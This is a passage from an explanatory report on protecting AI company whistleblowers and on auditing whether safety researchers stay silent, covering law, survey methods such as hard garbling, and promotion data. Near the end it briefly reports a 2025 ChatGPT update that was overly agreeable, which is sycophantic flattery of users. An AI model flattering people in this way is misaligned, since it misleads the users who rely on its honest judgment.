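Even a strong whistleblower claim can take many years to resolve. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He said traders pressed him to slant them, and he told his supervisor. UBS dismissed him in 2012, soon after a good review. A jury sided with him in 2017, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. In February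 2025, 13 years after the dismissal, an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had explained "contributing factor" too loosely to the jury.

### What happens to whistleblowers elsewhere

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees revealed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. But 82% of the employees whose names became public lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

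That figure comes from frauds serious enough to become public, so it probably exaggerates the danger for a researcher who reports a weak filter. It leaves out employees whose companies listened and fixed the problem. Surveys cover more ordinary cases, but their results depend on what people call retaliation. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research group, 44% of US employees who had reported misconduct said in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79% said so in 2020. Employers are very unlikely to have become that much worse in three years, so neither figure is a good estimate of the risk.

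People who relied on legal protection have often lost their cases. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. The legal scholar Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6% of first-stage decisions in the law's first three years. Some claims were surely weak, but others failed because of narrow definitions before anyone considered whether the employer had retaliated. Claims under SB 53 could fail the same way because its definition of a covered employee is unclear.

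Winning may not cover the loss either. Suppose Ruth earned $400,000 in salary and $1.2 million in vesting equity each year, and needed six months to find an equally good job. She would lose $200,000 in salary and $600,000 in equity. If only salary counted, the federal bill would entitle her to twice her lost salary, or $400,000, which is half of what she lost. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly because courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts. They also want it to forbid employers from using a worker's visa status to retaliate.

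Rewards seem to help more people come forward. In health care, where US law lets people who expose fraud against the government share in the money it recovers, Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. None of the AI laws offers a reward. A reward for preventing a disaster would be hard to calculate, and a large payment could encourage exaggerated reports.

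### The case for secrecy

Companies have a reasonable case for restricting disclosures to outsiders, even when the person who wants to make them is sincere and right. For example, a report that a model can help make a weapon may include the dangerous instructions the model gave.

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the Right to Warn letter for putting trust inside the company at risk. He argued that product staff would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to go public about a launch whenever they felt morally obliged to. This is a serious objection to the letter's fourth principle, but a much weaker one to letting researchers report confidentially to a regulator.

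A regulator could receive full technical details without making them public if its staff had security clearances, secure storage and enough expertise to judge a test. The researcher could file a short summary for many officials and a sealed annex for the few who need the details. California has some of these safeguards under SB 53, which exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. The Attorney General must also consider security and trade secrets before passing the reports on, and from 2027 will publish anonymised information about them each year. PolicyRisk describes a House bill, H.R. 9925, that would create a confidential channel for reporting safety incidents and let companies withhold sensitive material from the public while giving the regulator unredacted copies.

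Confidential reporting achieves little if the recipient can't act. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53 also leaves unclear who counts as a "federal authority", and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* questions whether a member of Congress would.

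Trade-secret law has a similar gap. Since 2016, US federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law, and includes details of a model's design, may not be protected. Congress could close the gap by extending the protection to people who report substantial and specific dangers to a designated agency.

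The EU directive protects researchers who go public after trying every confidential channel without getting an adequate answer. It also protects those who go public straight away because of an imminent danger to the public interest. The California and Illinois AI laws and the federal bill protect only reports made to authorities or inside the company, so a researcher in San Francisco who gave information to a newspaper would have to rely largely on the company's promises.

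## Checking whether researchers speak freely

If a safety team filed no formal objections last year, its members may have agreed with every launch, settled their disagreements while reviewing drafts, or been too afraid to file. Counting complaints about retaliation doesn't help much, because people who fear retaliation may also fear complaining about it. Surveys at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggested that about a fifth of employees thought speaking up could bring reprisals, but the offices that handle such complaints told NRC staff that together they had received about five in three years.

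Complaints also tend to miss the most likely penalty for dissent, a lower performance rating. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids subtle retaliation, such as deliberately isolating someone, but adds that retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". The exception is reasonable, since otherwise a dissenter could call any criticism of their work retaliation. But a low rating given as punishment could pass as performance management, so an auditor needs to see ratings as well as complaints.

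### What staff at AI companies have said so far

The existing surveys and interviews don't reliably show how many safety researchers keep quiet. In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on AI risks commissioned by the US State Department. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) says that Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts for the report, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone published some employees' private concerns without naming the people or the companies. One employee worried that their company couldn't contain the kind of AI it expected to build soon. Many thought they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public, which the honest adviser in Morris's model also fears.

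The Gladstone report is now mostly of historical interest. It predates the Right to Warn letter, SB 53 and embedded assessors, and its 200 experts were not a sample of AI company staff.

Recent journalism has a similar limitation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, which is enough to establish that the fear exists, but reporters mostly hear from people willing to talk to them. The fear also doesn't establish that employees stay silent at work, since they can be afraid of a model and still tell their managers so every week.

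*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. The 82% figure deserves little weight, because the question covers both dangerous models and exaggerated sales demos, and "AI workers" may include people who have never worked with a frontier model. Nobody can generalise from the figure without also knowing how many people responded and how the agency found them.

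AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, is surveying staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI about what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI uses questions that only insiders could answer to filter out impostors. It plans to publish a report. Because staff choose whether to take part, the results should be more useful for identifying obstacles than for measuring how common they are. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" on its page but says further down that it monitors metadata on survey completion to catch fake responses. There may be an innocent explanation, but AI safety researchers are likely to notice the discrepancy.

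Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked AI companies whether their policies protect people who report in good faith "rather than requiring certainty that violations occurred", and four companies answered yes. Finding out whether staff trust those policies requires asking the staff.

### What to ask in a survey

The NRC has surveyed its own staff about speaking up since the 1990s, and AI companies can learn from its mistakes. In its agency-wide surveys, it asked employees about the general climate but never whether they had experienced a reprisal, and its 2018 study suggested adding that question. The psychological safety scales discussed earlier have a similar gap, since their items describe the team rather than what has happened to the respondent. An AI company could ask, "In the past 12 months, did you decide not to tell anyone with power to act about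 a concern that a particular model, test or launch was unsafe?"

The NRC also asked staff whether they agreed that using its dissent procedure had *no* negative effect on careers, so those who thought it did harm careers had to disagree. In 2014 the NRC reported that 18% of staff worried about their careers, while its later study gave a figure of about a third for 2015. Opinion may have worsened, or some of the change may come from confusion over the negative wording.

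A survey should include a follow-up question about why people kept quiet, with fear and futility as separate answers. About 15% of NRC employees in 2015 said they would not use the dissent procedures, and 82% of those cited possible negative consequences. But employees who were unsure weren't asked for their reasons, and they outnumbered those who said they would not.

There is no agreed level at which a board should start to worry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) historically treated fear of retaliation as potentially needing plant managers' attention when at least 20% of a nuclear plant's workers reported it. By the same rule of thumb, the NRC itself was a borderline case. Changes over time are easier to interpret if the survey wording stays the same. The share of NRC staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with no significant change after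 2009.

Survey results can be misleading when many researchers don't answer. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers respond and nine of them have withheld a concern. That is 15% of respondents, but the share of the whole group could be anywhere from 9% to 49%, depending on the other 40. The NRC study suggested that falling response rates might reflect dissatisfaction with what management had done about earlier surveys. Congress later required the NRC to report on its progress in acting on the study, and an AI company's board could require the same of leadership.

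Managers can influence the survey results by running the survey just after bonuses are paid, or by hinting that the team will lose its budget if the score is bad. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the date and wording. Managers should not see results for groups so small that someone could be identified.

### Letting people answer without giving themselves away

Some researchers won't trust any promise of anonymity. Randomized response is a survey method that protects them even if their manager sees their answers. Each person tosses a coin in private, says yes on heads whatever the truth, and answers truthfully on tails. A yes may then mean only that the coin landed heads.

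If s is the share of people who have withheld a concern, the expected share of yes answers is 0.5 + 0.5s. If 62% say yes, s is 2 × 0.62 − 1, or 24%. With 100 respondents, the standard error is

2 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 43%. A direct question to 100 people who all answered honestly would have a standard error of about 4 points. In a team of 12, the coin method's standard error would be 28 points, which makes it useless there.

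The method also protects people less than it seems to. In this example, a yes raises the chance that a particular person has withheld a concern from 24% to 39%, while a no reduces it to zero. A nervous researcher whose coin lands heads therefore has a reason to say no anyway. If a fifth of respondents always say no, the share of yes answers falls to just under 50% and the estimate falls to about zero. Fear among some of the staff would then make it look as if nobody at the company was withholding concerns.

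Chassang and Zehnder (2024) concluded in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that where people fear retaliation, randomized response should in theory do no better than asking directly. In an earlier version of the work (2019), they found that laboratory participants didn't behave quite as the theory predicted at first, but did once they could learn from other people's results. So randomized response may work better the first time a company uses it than in later surveys.

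Their alternative is hard garbling, in which software changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes" after people submit them. If it changes half of them, the arithmetic is the same as with the coin, since 24% plus half of the other 76% is again 62%. But nervous respondents can no longer opt out of protecting their colleagues, because even their own "no" may be recorded as a "yes".

Hard garbling has worked in a real company. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested it in phone surveys at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* explains that the researchers randomly divided 2,245 workers into nine groups, which got different combinations of survey techniques. These are approximate rates, without the complaints that the software added:

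| Problem | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Workers reporting it with hard garbling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 14% |

Direct questions missed most of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report when their answers were better protected. A registered follow-up trial, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, compares higher and lower rates of garbling at several factories. Nobody appears to have tried garbling at an AI company, where researchers may have less to fear than garment workers but would probably want to inspect the code that garbles their answers.

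A company could hide bad results by setting the rate of changed answers too high, which makes the estimate too noisy. In the example with 100 respondents, changing 20% of the "no" answers gives a standard error of about 6 points, and changing 90% gives one of about 26. An outside evaluator should therefore set the rate and run the software. Staff need to know in advance that the software will record some of them as having withheld a concern when they haven't, and the company has to promise not to act on any individual answer.

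### Comparing private forecasts with official ones

An evaluator can look for signs that researchers held something back by comparing their own forecasts with the team's. Unlike a survey, this doesn't require anyone to admit to holding back. Suppose the team's report to leadership gives a 15% chance that outside testers will get past a new filter within 100 hours. The evaluator asks each researcher privately for their own estimate, and the median is 30%.

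The private question should come just after researchers have approved the official figure. If it comes a week earlier, discussion or new evidence during that week may explain any difference between their private answers and the official figure.

One such gap could be an accident of drafting. But if gaps were equally likely in either direction, the official figure would be the more reassuring one in at least nine of ten assessments only about 1% of the time. Gaps in both directions suggest careless writing more than pressure from above. The evaluator should also score both sets of forecasts once the results are in, because a group can privately exaggerate a risk, and a lower official figure isn't a problem if it is more accurate.

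Researchers who suspect that their manager will see their private estimates can repeat the official figure, so finding no gap between the two proves little unless the researchers trust the evaluator. Leadership can also prevent the comparison by removing numbers from risk reports, since a private estimate of 30% can't be compared numerically with an official statement of "moderate concern".

### Following dissenters' careers

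Promotion records show what happened to people, whatever anyone says in a survey, but safety teams are small. Suppose a company promotes 15% of the 10 researchers who gave contradicting assessments (one or two people) and 30% of the 50 who didn't. The gap is 15 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 10 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. Dissenters' chances could plausibly be 40 points worse than their colleagues' or 10 points better, so one team can't settle the matter. A single extra promotion among the dissenters would shrink the gap by 10 points.

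Combining data from several years or companies makes a real gap easier to detect. If the true gap were 15 points, about six groups of this size would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Six years of data on one team would give somewhat less statistical power than data on six separate teams, because many of the same people appear every year.

The evaluator has to compare dissenters with colleagues at the same company before combining the results. In this invented example, neither company penalises dissent:

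| | Dissenters promoted | Others promoted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-growing company | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| Slow-growing company | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Both together | 9 of 60 (15%) | 41 of 140 (29%) |

Most of the dissenters work at the company that promotes few people, which is the only reason the bottom row looks like strong evidence of a penalty.

Seniority can mislead in the same way. Senior researchers may object more often, and they also have fewer levels left to climb. Performance is harder to control for. Comparing people with the same rating would account for the possibility that weak researchers dissent more, but if managers punish dissent by lowering ratings, it would also hide the penalty the evaluator is looking for. Ratings from before the dissent are safer to use, as are scores from outside raters who didn't know the author's conclusion.

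A company could make its record look better by promoting one well-known dissenter, or by giving dissenters new titles and smaller equity grants. The evaluator should therefore use dated documents to decide who counts as a dissenter before looking at any outcomes, and those outcomes should include pay, equity and access to unreleased models. People who left have to stay in the data, because otherwise the company could improve its figures by driving dissenters out.

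### Filed objections and people who leave

The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes how often staff use its dissent procedures and how it resolves cases, while the State Department doesn't do this for its dissent channel. An AI company's board should at least know what share of objections changed a decision. That share is very uncertain when there are few objections. If two out of eight changed a decision, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

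The share of objections accepted is also easy to inflate. A company can accept objections to the wording of a report and reject every objection to a launch date, or researchers can learn to file only objections they are sure will be accepted. It is better to count delayed launches, added safeguards and corrected text separately. An outside expert should also read a random sample of the rejected objections and check whether the company's replies addressed them.

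An audit should also ask the people who filed objections about their experience. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three quarters of NRC staff who had filed objections reported a poor performance review afterwards. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The NRC survey of filers described earlier had much more favorable results, so an auditor who saw only one of the two surveys could badly misjudge the agency.

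Former employees can say things that current ones can't, but exit interviews often take place while people still want a good reference or a place in the next share sale, so they stay polite. In the NRC's exit survey, only 7% of respondents who left between January 2014 and March 2017 gave fear of reprisal as a factor in their decision. That figure may be accurate, or it may be low partly because some respondents were being tactful.

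An outside interviewer should contact everyone who has left in the past two years, because those who criticise the company in public are not typical of those who leave. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves with outside reviewers because of confidentiality agreements, or because everyone at the company gains when it releases a model or its value rises. Former employees who still own shares have the same interest. The company can deal with the confidentiality agreements by giving former employees written permission to speak to the interviewer. It can only partly avoid the problem of shared interest, by letting the interviewer promise anonymity and combine several people's answers before anyone at the company reads them.

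### When nobody has objected

Past incidents can help distinguish a team whose members agree from one whose members are afraid to disagree. For each serious problem discovered in the past year, the evaluator can ask who had suspected it beforehand and whether they told anyone who could act. If nobody had suspected it, the team may need better tests. If several people had, but neither the drafts nor the review comments mention it, they probably kept quiet. People tend to remember suspicions they never had, so a dated message to a colleague is better evidence than a recollection.

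In 2025, OpenAI released an overly agreeable ChatGPT update despite some testers' doubts. That case would pass this check. A low withholding rate among those testers would have suggested that they weren't afraid to speak up, but it wouldn't have shown how much weight OpenAI gave their warnings.

A team can also pass every check in this section because the company has hired only people who share leadership's view of the risks. They would have nothing to withhold, and their private forecasts would match their official ones. To find what such a team has missed, the board needs outsiders who don't share the team's assumptions to repeat some of its tests.
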